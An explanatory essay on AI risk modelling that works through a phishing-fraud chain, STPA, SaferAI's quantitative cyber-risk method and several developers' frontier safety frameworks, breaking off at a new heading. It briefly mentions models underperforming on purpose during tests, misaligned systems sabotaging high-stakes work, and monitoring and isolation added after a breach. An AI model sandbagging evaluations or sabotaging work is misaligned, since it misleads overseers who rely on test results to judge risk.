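A criminal group messages a bank's customers and offers them shares in a company that doesn't exist. Its members have written the messages themselves until now, but a language model could write more convincing ones. The chain from that model to a customer losing their savings has seven links.

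| Link | What happens | Role in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can write convincing messages | Precondition |
| Access | The group gets the model to write them | Precondition |
| Delivery | Messages get past spam filters and reach customers | Hazardous situation |
| Reply | A customer answers | The hazardous situation continues |
| Payment | The customer sends money | Hazardous event |
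| Failed recall | The bank tries to get the money back and can't | The last barrier fails |
| Lost savings | The customer no longer has the money | Harm |

The labels follow Guide 51. A customer is in a hazardous situation once the message arrives, because the fraud can reach them. The payment is a hazardous event, which becomes a near miss if the bank recalls the money in time. An analyst could reasonably place the hazardous event earlier, at the reply, but only the last link in the chain is harm. The capability and the access to it are preconditions only for this route to fraud, because the group was already defrauding people without a model.

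### Multiplying the links

The usual way to put a number on such a chain is:

expected harm = attempts × the product of the link probabilities × loss per case

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk in essentially this way, multiplying how often a sequence of events starts by the probability that it runs to the end and by the size of the resulting harm.

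Suppose the group sends 1,000,000 messages and 20% of them get through, which is 200,000. Of the people who receive one, 0.5% reply (1,000). Of those who reply, 5% pay (50). The bank fails to recover 60% of the payments (30), and each of these costs the customer £4,000 on average:

1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.005 × 0.05 × 0.6 × £4,000 = £120,000

This is an average over many campaigns of the same kind, so a particular campaign might produce 24 losses or 37.

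The model's capability affects the result of this calculation only if it changes one of the numbers. Suppose the model's messages double the reply rate to 1%. The table shows the result, and also what happens if the bank starts holding suspicious payments for a day, which cuts the unrecovered share from 60% to 10%, or if the group has only enough staff to handle 1,000 replies.

| Case | Replies handled | Payments | Losses | Total |
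|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1,000 | 50 | 30 | £120,000 |
| Model doubles replies | 2,000 | 100 | 60 | £240,000 |
| No model, bank hold | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | £20,000 |
| Model doubles replies, bank hold | 2,000 | 100 | 10 | £40,000 |
| Model doubles replies, staff for only 1,000, no hold | 1,000 | 50 | 30 | £120,000 |

The model writes messages equally well in every row where it appears, but it adds £120,000 of harm if nothing else changes, £20,000 if the bank holds payments, and nothing if the group has too few staff. The model still doubles losses when the bank holds payments, so someone who looked only at the ratio would miss the difference between an extra £20,000 and an extra £120,000.

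Halving any one of the probabilities halves the total, so no link is arithmetically more important than the others. The links differ in how far someone can lower their probabilities and in the drawbacks of doing so. The bank's hold works whether a model, a person or a telephone call deceived the customer, but it also delays honest payments. A refusal by the model would stop only the fraud that depends on the model, though it would do so before anyone received a message.

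The staff shortage is a bottleneck, a link that limits the total whatever happens before it. Analysts can easily miss it because it isn't a probability, and the formula gives £240,000 for the last row unless they cap the number of replies. The shortage may also be temporary. If the group lets the model answer the replies as well, the total goes back up to £240,000. This requires the model to keep up a plausible conversation for days, which a test of single messages wouldn't measure. For this group, a modest improvement in conversation would add more harm than a large improvement in writing the opening message.

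The probability of access should multiply only the harm that the model adds, because a group that can't use the model goes back to writing its own messages. Suppose the developer's safeguards stop half of all such groups from using the model, and there is no bank hold. The average harm is then £120,000 + 0.5 × £120,000 = £180,000. Multiplying the full £240,000 by a half would give £120,000, which is the average harm without the model, as if the safeguards had made the model harmless.

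### Why each probability has to be conditional

Multiplying the links is valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier links. The 5% who pay must be 5% of the people who replied, not of customers in general. With a vertical bar for "given that", the chain is:

P(loss) = P(delivered) × P(reply | delivered) × P(payment | reply) × P(not recovered | payment)

Using the average payment rate across all recipients, instead of the rate among those who reply, can change the answer a lot. Suppose half of the 200,000 recipients are trusting and half are wary. Among the trusting, 0.9% reply, and 9% of those who reply pay. Among the wary, the figures are 0.1% and 1%. The averages across all recipients are 0.5% and 5%, as in the original example, and multiplying them through gives 50 payments. The actual total is 82, with 81 payments from the trusting half and 1 from the wary half, because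 trusting people send nine out of ten replies. The right figure for the payment link is 8.2%, the rate among people who replied.

The same effect can make the model look more harmful than it is. If crude messages put off everyone except the most trusting customers, the extra 1,000 replies the model attracts will come from warier people. If only 2% of them pay, there are 70 payments totalling £168,000 instead of 100 totalling £240,000.

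The number of attempts may also depend on the later links. If fraud becomes more profitable, more groups will try it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture this connection between the probability of success and the number of attackers. They also warn that if testers fail to bring out what a model can do, or the model underperforms on purpose, every estimate that uses the test results will be too low. This would affect many links at once and make the chain's overall estimate of harm too low as well.

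An average loss of £4,000 per case could mean 30 customers who each lose £4,000, or 27 who lose £1,000 and 3 who lose £31,000. The total is £120,000 either way, but the three large losses might be people's pensions. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling rare, very large losses separately, because their method probably underestimates the total where such losses account for much of the harm.

### The same fraud in STPA

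In Nancy Leveson's method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the analyst starts instead with the losses people want to avoid and works back to the decisions that could cause them. The result is a list of things to prevent, without probabilities. For the bank's payment service, the analysis might go as follows.

**Losses.** Customers lose their savings, or they miss an important payment of their own, such as a deposit on a house.

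**System-level hazards** are preventable states of the whole payment service. In one, the bank has released a customer's money to an account that fraudsters control. In another, the bank is withholding money that a customer needs to make a payment on time.

The analyst draws a diagram of the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The bank's fraud team sets the rules for its screening software, which releases or holds payments. Customers give and confirm instructions, and staff can lift a hold or ask another bank to return the money.

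**Unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways: nobody gives it when it is needed, someone gives it when it does damage, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. In this case:

- The software does not hold a payment to a fraudster's account.
- The software holds a genuine house deposit.
- Staff ask for the money back after the fraudsters have emptied the account.
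- Staff end a hold before they have checked where the money is going.

**Loss scenarios.** The analyst now asks why this would happen. Staff might end a hold too soon because the customer calls and insists that she knows her adviser. She has exchanged messages with him for three weeks. He writes well, answers all her questions, and has told her what the bank will ask. The staff's script tells them to look for clumsy writing, but his messages have none.

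The model's capability appears here as a causal factor in one unsafe control action, alongside the script, the staff's training and perhaps a long queue of calls. It isn't on the list of hazards because it is not a state of the payment service, and the bank couldn't remove it. In another scenario, which needs no AI, the bank updates its list of suspicious accounts once a week, and the group opened its account two days ago. A check on newly opened accounts would help in both scenarios.

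The result is similar if the AI developer does the analysis for its own chat service. One system-level hazard might be that the service is supplying messages for a fraud. An unsafe control action might be that the monitoring software doesn't suspend an account that has asked for 5,000 versions of the same investment offer. The model's writing skill is again one of several causal factors, along with a weak filter and careless checks on new accounts.

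Applying STPA to AI requires deciding where the model belongs in the control structure. In a chat service, the model is mainly something the developer controls, through training, filters and monitoring. But if the bank used a language model to decide which payments to hold, the model would be a controller. STPA analysts then ask what information a controller has about the process it controls, and how that information could be wrong. For ordinary software, they can look up the variables and rules in the design. A language model has no such design to consult, so it is safer to assume it could misread a payment in many ways and to restrict its commands from outside, for example by requiring staff to approve the release of any payment above £1,000.

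*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) recommends STPA for risks with feedback loops and interacting parts, and traditional techniques for linear risks. The fraud looks linear in the first table, but the group can respond to the bank's hold, for example by having the adviser tell the customer what the bank will ask. If a model made this coaching good enough to raise the unrecovered share from 10% to 30%, total losses with both the model and the hold in place would rise from £40,000 to £120,000, the same as before either existed. Measuring the hold's effect on last year's fraud would not reveal this increase.

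STPA is better than the formula at finding that kind of weakness, but it doesn't measure how large the weakness is. A bank that can afford only one improvement needs numbers to tell whether the outdated script or the outdated list causes larger losses.

### Six steps and nine cyberattacks

The fraud example could simply assume its numbers, but for a real AI model someone has to find them. The most detailed published attempt is the December 2025 work by Murray and other researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, with co-authors from several other institutions. Their method has six steps:

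1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, and keep the most important combinations.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these factors for a world without useful AI, from historical rates, incident reports and case studies.
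4. Choose something measurable that indicates what a model can do, which in practice means its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation, drawing values at random from the experts' ranges again and again, to get a spread of possible totals.

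Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs who redirect invoice payments by phishing to a leading state's spies stealing missile designs. They measured harm in dollars per year. They took the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and asked how likely each step was to succeed if the one before it had.

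Almost every step relies on expert judgement, the fifth most heavily. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each made about 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware against a small company, then discussed them with the others and made them again. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI. Another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. These lapses are understandable in a tedious job, but they also show how little the final number depends on measurement.

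Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the other eight the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to answer as five invented experts. One human expert then looked for implausible answers. On the ransomware scenario, which had both human and model estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

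With the best models of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase in amateur phishing. It fell for ransomware against large companies and for state espionage. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the falls. In the simulated experts' estimates, current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and the estimated ranges were narrower than the lopsided baseline ranges, which lowered the average. The second reason is an artefact of the method, so the falls are weak evidence that AI makes spies less effective.

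The researchers also worked out how much each factor contributed to the increases, dividing the credit on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. Suppose the fraudsters' model doubled replies and also raised delivery from 20% to 30%. The total would triple, to £360,000. The doubling would get ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or 63%, of the credit, and the better delivery would get 37%. No factor was consistently the largest contributor across the nine cyber scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest. The simulated experts' reasons for this included a lack of infrastructure and a greater risk of attracting the police, limits much like the fraud group's shortage of staff.

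The phishing result is the closest to the fraud example, but the evidence for it is indirect. The two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, test hacking skills such as finding flaws in code, and Murray and colleagues report finding no suitable benchmark for social engineering, the manipulation of people. The phishing result, the largest increase in the study, therefore rests on a language model's guess about how well another model would write deceptive emails, given how well it hacks.

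Even a relevant score takes some work to use. The best published result on BountyBench was five solved tasks, which the researchers had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. This didn't match their experts' estimates, which were for models that could solve every task up to some point in the ranking. The researchers added up the five ranks, which makes 113, and looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks added up to no more than that. The ranks of tasks 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the model as able to solve everything up to task 14. This may be a reasonable compromise, but it credits the model with easy tasks it failed and treats three harder tasks it solved as beyond it.

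Two other simplifications push the estimates up, while the cautious simulated experts push them down. The researchers assumed that attackers have full access to a model's abilities, and they didn't model how defenders would respond. In the fraud example, this would mean leaving out both the safeguards and any new hold. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first.

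The strongest argument for publishing the probabilities in a risk model is that other people can find the ones they disagree with. A small experiment by Murray and colleagues supports this. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to one of their expert reviewers, who objected to all three. One reviewer on one occasion isn't much evidence, and this kind of review doesn't help with errors that all the experts share.

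In its glossary, the cyber study says that a hazard in AI is often a model's capability, a usage that Khlaaf and Myers West reject. But the researchers still do the rest of the analysis, starting with the capability and then estimating the attackers, the steps and the damage.

### Bands instead of point estimates

Wisakanto and colleagues take their method, probabilistic risk assessment, from industries where analysts have better data. In a nuclear power plant, engineers trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and combine the known failure rates of the parts involved. A neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system might fail in a way the analysts didn't include in their diagram. The fraud poses a similar problem because people can change their methods. A group that can't get past the bank's hold may start asking for cryptocurrency,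 and the analysts would then need to trace a new chain.

The framework begins with a list of places to look for hazards. *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, on the PRA for AI website, uses the same four headings as the bottleneck analysis: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and the areas where harm appears. Assessors work forwards from the system's features and backwards from the possible harms. For the fraud, they might start with the model's skill at dealing with people and the speed and scale at which it can operate, and trace these to the heading for individuals' economic opportunities. A bank's analyst could start from that heading and arrive at the same chain without first thinking about language models.

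A capability in this scheme is a "source aspect" rather than a hazard. The hazards are the potential harms or vulnerabilities that come from it or that it makes possible. This is closer to STPA than to the glossary in the cyber study, although both treat the capability as the start of a path.

Assessors then estimate likelihood and severity. According to Murray and colleagues, the likelihood estimate multiplies three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows from the misuse. This shorter version of the fraud chain is quicker to fill in, but the spam filter, the customer's doubts and the bank's hold are all combined in the last probability, so an assessor could easily overlook one of them. Breaking a scenario into smaller parts, which Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend, reduces that risk.

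Assessors choose bands, typically an order of magnitude wide, instead of giving exact figures. They have reference examples to guide them, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. In the fraud example, £120,000 and £240,000 would both fall between £100,000 and £1 million, so the report card might not show that the model had doubled the losses. It would show the effect of the bank's hold, which brings the total down to £40,000. The bands lose detail, but human and simulated experts can differ by a factor of ten on the same scenario, so perhaps nobody can estimate losses precisely enough to detect a doubling.

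The people who fill in the workbook use their own judgement to decide which paths to follow and which band each estimate belongs in, and there have been few past failures to check their decisions against. Wisakanto and colleagues deal with this mainly by requiring assessors to write down their evidence, assumptions and reasoning. Someone who thinks a likelihood is ten times too low can then look up why the assessor chose it.

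### Pathways without numbers

Chin's paper covers six catastrophic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For each, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence but leaves out probabilities. Chin then draws a flowchart of one scenario, marks where someone could intervene, and compares the risk with a historical event, such as the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, which killed five people.

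For weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For the fraud, the hazard would be a model that writes convincing messages, the event a payment, and the consequence lost savings. This three-part form leaves out the bank's hold, which a flowchart could include.

Chin uses Guide 51's definition of a hazard and admits that there is "some subjectivity" in deciding which source of risk to call one. Chin chooses capabilities because they are dual-use, meaning they can do good or harm, and adds that the choice fits developers' focus on capability assessments, which often reflects hazard analysis in safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West argue almost the reverse, that capability tests have been displacing that kind of analysis. Fitting developers' practice is a weak argument for Chin's choice.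 Chin also changes what counts as the hazard within the paper. In the flowchart for biological weapons, it is a design tool that someone develops and releases, which is closer to a system in a setting than to a bare capability.

This approach relies on judgement for nearly everything, including the choice of risks, the one scenario drawn for each, and the labels. Chin acknowledges that the pathways are incomplete and that other scenarios are plausible. The flowchart for sudden loss of control follows a work of fiction in which a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and drones. The flowchart can help people think about where to intervene, but it is not evidence of how likely the scenario is.

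Even so, the qualitative version finds paths to harm that a search starting from dangerous capabilities would miss. In Chin's environmental scenario, the hazard is data centres that use a lot of energy, and in the geopolitical one it is international relations made unstable by the race to build AI. The other four of the six hazards are AI systems with certain capabilities, but testing any particular model would measure almost nothing about these two.

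## How frontier safety frameworks use the terms

Developers' frontier safety frameworks mostly start from something a model can do, so they rarely address data centres' energy use or tensions between states. This is a mistake only if the company stops at the test result. Whether it does depends partly on how its framework uses the terms and partly on what the framework requires after testing.

### OpenAI's definitions

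The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains current until its rewrite, and much of it dates back to 2023, according to the Free Press Journal. OpenAI describes the framework as a process for preparing for "capabilities that could introduce new risks of severe harm", which treats capabilities, risks and harm as distinct.

The framework concentrates on three areas of capability that OpenAI calls Tracked Categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an area qualifies only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A risk counts as plausible only if someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm that advanced AI makes possible.

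OpenAI then writes a threat model for each area and uses it to set two thresholds. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, approves the threat models.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists capabilities and risks in separate columns. In biology, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a dangerous new agent comparable to the worst known ones, or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. The corresponding risk is that this ability spreads, which could cause millions of deaths "with few available societal safeguards". The framework therefore distinguishes the model's ability, the possible spread of that ability,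 and the resulting harm. A safety engineer could still object that OpenAI uses "risk" for a scenario without giving its probability.

### How a score comes to stand for a pathway

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests. These are scores, chosen in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The score is a proxy for the capability, which is in turn a proxy for the pathway in the threat model.

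Suppose the indicative threshold on a test of laboratory knowledge is 70 out of 100. A model scores 75, and the Safety Advisory Group decides that it has High capability. OpenAI then returns to the pathways to identify the plausible ways in which the proposed deployment could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards for each one, and decide how to measure whether they work. If another model scores 60, and nothing else suggests that it has High capability, the framework does not require OpenAI to do this.

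The charge of conflation is therefore mostly wrong about models that cross a threshold, because OpenAI's procedure examines the causal route to harm again before release. The charge is more accurate about models that stay below the threshold. Suppose OpenAI gave 100 million people access to the model that scored 60 and connected it to an online laboratory that runs experiments on request, but gave only 30 vetted biologists access to the model that scored 75. The weaker model might pose more risk, but nobody could tell this from the two scores. A careful tester could reduce the problem by connecting the laboratory during the test, but could not reproduce the effect of 100 million users.

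OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity worked as intended with its model Astra. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it was pausing internal work on Astra until the work met stricter security controls. At that point OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might reach the Critical level. It confirmed the level on 1 September, explaining that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The classification describes what Astra can do when given those tools and access, and OpenAI acted without waiting for Astra to harm anyone.

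### Persuasion and the European code

The criteria also determine which capabilities OpenAI doesn't track. The first version of the framework covered persuasion, and its Critical level was content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act against their own interests. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that the revised version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that the risks of persuasion "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". In the newsletter post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi rejects this argument but grants that many aspects of persuasion call for a society-wide response.

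OpenAI gave the criteria but, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, did not explain why the areas it left out don't meet them. This makes the decision hard to check. Perhaps OpenAI thinks that a manipulation campaign would work slowly enough for people to respond, or that nobody can measure it. Better measurement would remove only the second reason.

OpenAI reintroduced manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, under its own heading. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, but the governance framework also has to fit the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

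Companies can sign the EU's code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria, and must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code treats a model's capabilities as one source of these risks, alongside its propensities and affordances. This is close to ISO 31073's idea of a risk source, and more precise than OpenAI's framework.

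The code also requires signatories to analyze more of the causal chain. They have to develop scenarios for each risk, model how it could lead to harm, and estimate the probability and severity of that harm. But to decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to define tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities or risk estimates. A company could therefore estimate a risk carefully and still decide whether to accept it on the basis of capabilities.

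### Anthropic's thresholds for use

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 from July, has a table of "capability or usage" thresholds. It lists four kinds of AI system:

- systems that significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons
- systems that can replace the few world-leading experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
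- systems that could sabotage high-stakes work if they were misaligned
- systems that can automate, or dramatically speed up, research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself

The threshold for sabotage departs furthest from a pure capability. A system reaches it only if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The first two conditions describe the setting, so the same model could be below the threshold when it answers customers' questions and above it when it helps to train its successor. This threshold would come close to meeting Leveson's definition of a hazard, which requires a state of the whole system.

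The threshold for automated research also mixes kinds of evidence. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of a company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled its usual rate and automation is a plausible reason. In Anthropic's example, developers normally scale up effective training ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate would mean achieving two years' growth, an 81-fold increase, in one year. The ability to replace researchers is a capability, but a doubled rate of progress is an outcome, and Anthropic would have to judge what caused it.

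Anthropic's wording is still occasionally imprecise. Just before the table, the policy refers to "risk thresholds", although none of its thresholds specifies a probability of harm. A reader could conclude that Anthropic has measured the risk at each threshold, but each threshold describes a situation in which Anthropic expects the risk to be high.

Anthropic comes closer to assessing risk in its Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. For each threat model, it has to present evidence about capabilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards, analyse the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to quantify the remaining risk. But a report that follows these rules has to go beyond test results, so the complaint that the analysis remains undone applies less to Anthropic than to a company that only publishes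 scores.

In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises less about what will happen when a model crosses a threshold. Version 2.2 committed the company to pause training if a new model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place. Version 3 removed the general commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic explains that if one developer stopped and others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The policy also separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to maintain on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry but can't promise to adopt alone.

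Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to make a compelling case that it had left out no threat model representing a substantial amount of risk, which is close to the aim of a hazard analysis. On the choice of threat models, the current list of contents for a Risk Report requires only the criteria Anthropic used, which is easier to satisfy.

### Google DeepMind's levels and Meta's outcomes

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels". Version 3.0, from September 2025, links these levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define the phrase, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to uplift in reference scenarios, so the threshold includes some route to harm. The previous version was more concrete and mentioned help with dual-use scientific protocols.

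When a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind recommends a degree of security on a scale from RAND, an American think tank. In one case, its reason is that someone with unrestricted access to the model could use it to develop still more powerful models, which might have lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. For misuse after release, the framework is less definite and lists measures that the company "may include". For misalignment, Google DeepMind calls its levels exploratory and sets no criteria for how much risk it would accept.

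Meta's framework, from February 2025, works in the opposite direction. It starts with catastrophic outcomes, then describes threat scenarios that could produce them, and finally lists the capabilities that would enable each scenario. In one example, the outcome is the automated compromise of a large company's well-protected network. In the scenario, an attacker gets in, finds sensitive data, and steals it or demands a ransom. The enabling capability is reliably solving hard hacking exercises at the level of a professional.

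This order resembles Leveson's, which also starts from the losses people want to avoid. But it doesn't guarantee that the outcomes are harms. A compromised network is arguably a hazardous event, since the company may detect the intruder before losing anything. Another of Meta's outcomes, widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams, is clearly a harm.

Meta's framework sets out the causal chain more clearly than OpenAI's, but its trigger is narrow. Meta commits to stopping development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and safeguards can't reduce the risk enough. If a criminal could carry out the same scenario with a competitor's model, it is unclear whether Meta's model would meet the first condition, even if its release doubled the number of criminals who could do it.

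### Twelve frameworks and their scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates twelve developers' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which SaferAI's researchers adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%.

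The scores for risk modelling matter most for the dispute about terms. Risk modelling means working out, step by step, how a risk could turn into harm. The score depends on whether the company uses and publishes risk models for all its areas (40%), how well it explains its method (40%), and whether outsiders validate the models (20%).

| Developer | Models used and published | Method | Outside validation | Risk modelling overall |
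|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 50% | 39% | 25% | 41% |
| xAI | 50% | 2% | 50% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 21% | 50% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 9% | 25% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 9% | 0% | 13% |

Meta and xAI scored highest because they publish concrete routes to harm. xAI sets out five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, and the study describes this as the best published example. But xAI also had the lowest score for reducing risks, 5%, so a company can describe the steps to harm well without saying much about how it will prevent them.

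Some companies that used the engineers' vocabulary also scored low. Nvidia's framework mentions a repository of potential hazards and defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability. Cohere rates both the likelihood and the severity of harms. Nvidia scored 14% for risk modelling and Cohere 9%, because neither connects its ratings to particular scenarios. No developer publishes probabilities or severities for its risk models.

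The study also criticises OpenAI's risk modelling for being "only completed after already deciding what to track". OpenAI's criteria do require a causal pathway before it tracks an area, but one pathway is enough, and OpenAI looks for the others only afterwards. An area that nobody proposes never gets a threat model, so the modelling can't show that an area is missing from the list.

This matters more because the frameworks contain few commitments to look for new areas of risk. Nine of the twelve scored 0% for commitments to identify unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. OpenAI's original framework did better. In it, OpenAI set out a dedicated programme for finding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

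The exact percentages have several limitations. The researchers scored published commitments, which may be stronger or weaker than what a company does, and they checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good. They adapted the criteria from a risk management framework that some of them had helped to write. SaferAI also contributed to the framework of G42, which came third overall. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2, so they don't cover its Risk Reports. However, the researchers published their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so companies can identify any they dispute.

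### Threat models that stay private

Developers can reply that they have threat models but can't safely publish them. A detailed route from a chatbot to a working pathogen would help attackers as well as critics. Anthropic cites public safety, along with legal duties, trade secrets and privacy, as a reason for removing material from Risk Reports. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves its threat models, and outside experts contribute information but don't validate the result.

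Secrecy explains only part of the low scores. The study's criteria already allow companies to remove dangerous details from published risk models. Even if OpenAI had received full marks for using and publishing its risk models, its score for risk modelling would have risen only from 18% to about 48%. Much of the remaining score depends on the method, which a company can usually explain without revealing dangerous details.

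Anthropic's policy partly solves this problem. The company will disclose each redaction and try to give a brief reason for it. If a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and the redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. The reviewer must also report whether the missing material matters to any disagreement with Anthropic. This requirement doesn't cover ordinary reports, although Anthropic intends to work towards reviewing those too. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, can also request a review.

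### Links that a threshold can hide

A private threat model may cover every step from capability to harm, but decision-makers who see only whether an AI model has crossed a threshold can miss four kinds of information.

Exposure and barriers outside the AI system can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a model remains just below the High threshold for biology for a year, during which a large supplier of synthetic DNA stops checking its orders for dangerous sequences. A novice with the model now has a better chance of getting the materials for a weapon, so the risk has risen even though the model's test score hasn't. Similarly, if a government improved its stock of vaccines, the risk would fall but the model's position relative to the threshold would not change.

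OpenAI considered outside barriers when it noted how few safeguards society has against a new pathogen, but its thresholds only concern models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI and Anthropic 0%, Meta 25% and Google DeepMind 50% for monitoring changes outside their models. A developer can't reasonably watch every DNA supplier, but it could list the outside barriers its threshold depends on, so that others can notice when one fails. Anthropic plans something similar for new biological and chemical weapons. It intends to identify the most worrying routes and recommend to policymakers how to detect and respond to them.

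Separate thresholds can also miss capabilities that are dangerous only in combination. For example, OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion as a danger in itself, but recognises that an independent attacker may need it. It includes successful social engineering "when needed" in its definition of long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Long-range autonomy is one of OpenAI's "Research Categories", which are separate from its Tracked Categories and which it studies but hasn't yet given full thresholds.

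Suppose a model is poor at finding flaws in software but good at impersonating an employee on the telephone. It persuades a company's help desk to reset a password, then patiently works through the files it can now open. On a test of hacking skill, it might score well below OpenAI's High threshold, and its result on a test of patience would seem harmless. OpenAI could detect this risk by testing the whole attack, including the telephone call, but its published categories don't guarantee such a test. Meta's scenarios suit this problem better, because a scenario can require several capabilities at once.

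Some harms don't require a dangerous capability. Suppose a chain of pharmacies uses a language model to calculate children's doses from their weight, and once in 10,000 prescriptions the model reads a weight in pounds as kilograms. Over 20 million prescriptions, 2,000 children would get about 2.2 times the right dose. The model has no unusual capabilities, and a more capable one would make fewer mistakes. Evaluators using a framework that covers dangerous capabilities would have no reason to flag it.

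Anthropic responds that its policy covers only catastrophic risks, and that its usage policy and its research on the effects of AI on society deal with other concerns. OpenAI takes a similar position on harms below its minimum severity. This division of labour makes sense for the pharmacies, because a pharmacist who checks the doses is better placed to catch the error than a developer who doesn't know about the chain. But it works only if the pharmacies understand that a model "below all thresholds" isn't necessarily safe.

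Finally, a framework that concentrates on a model's answers can neglect the system around it. OpenAI's three main safeguards against misuse are training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, and limiting access to people OpenAI trusts. All three are aimed at malicious users, but the Hugging Face breach involved no such user and happened while the models were still in testing. The framework generally required safeguards against misuse before external release, and extended them to development only for models at the Critical level, so they did not apply to tests of less capable models.

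OpenAI's framework also covers misaligned models, and lists human oversight and restricted permissions among the ways to control them. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI added several measures of this kind only after the breach, including stronger isolation from the internet and a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. OpenAI also acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A safety engineer working out how harm could spread from the test environment would have had reason to ask for such measures whatever the model's score, because a less capable model with an open connection can still do damage.

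## Capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk

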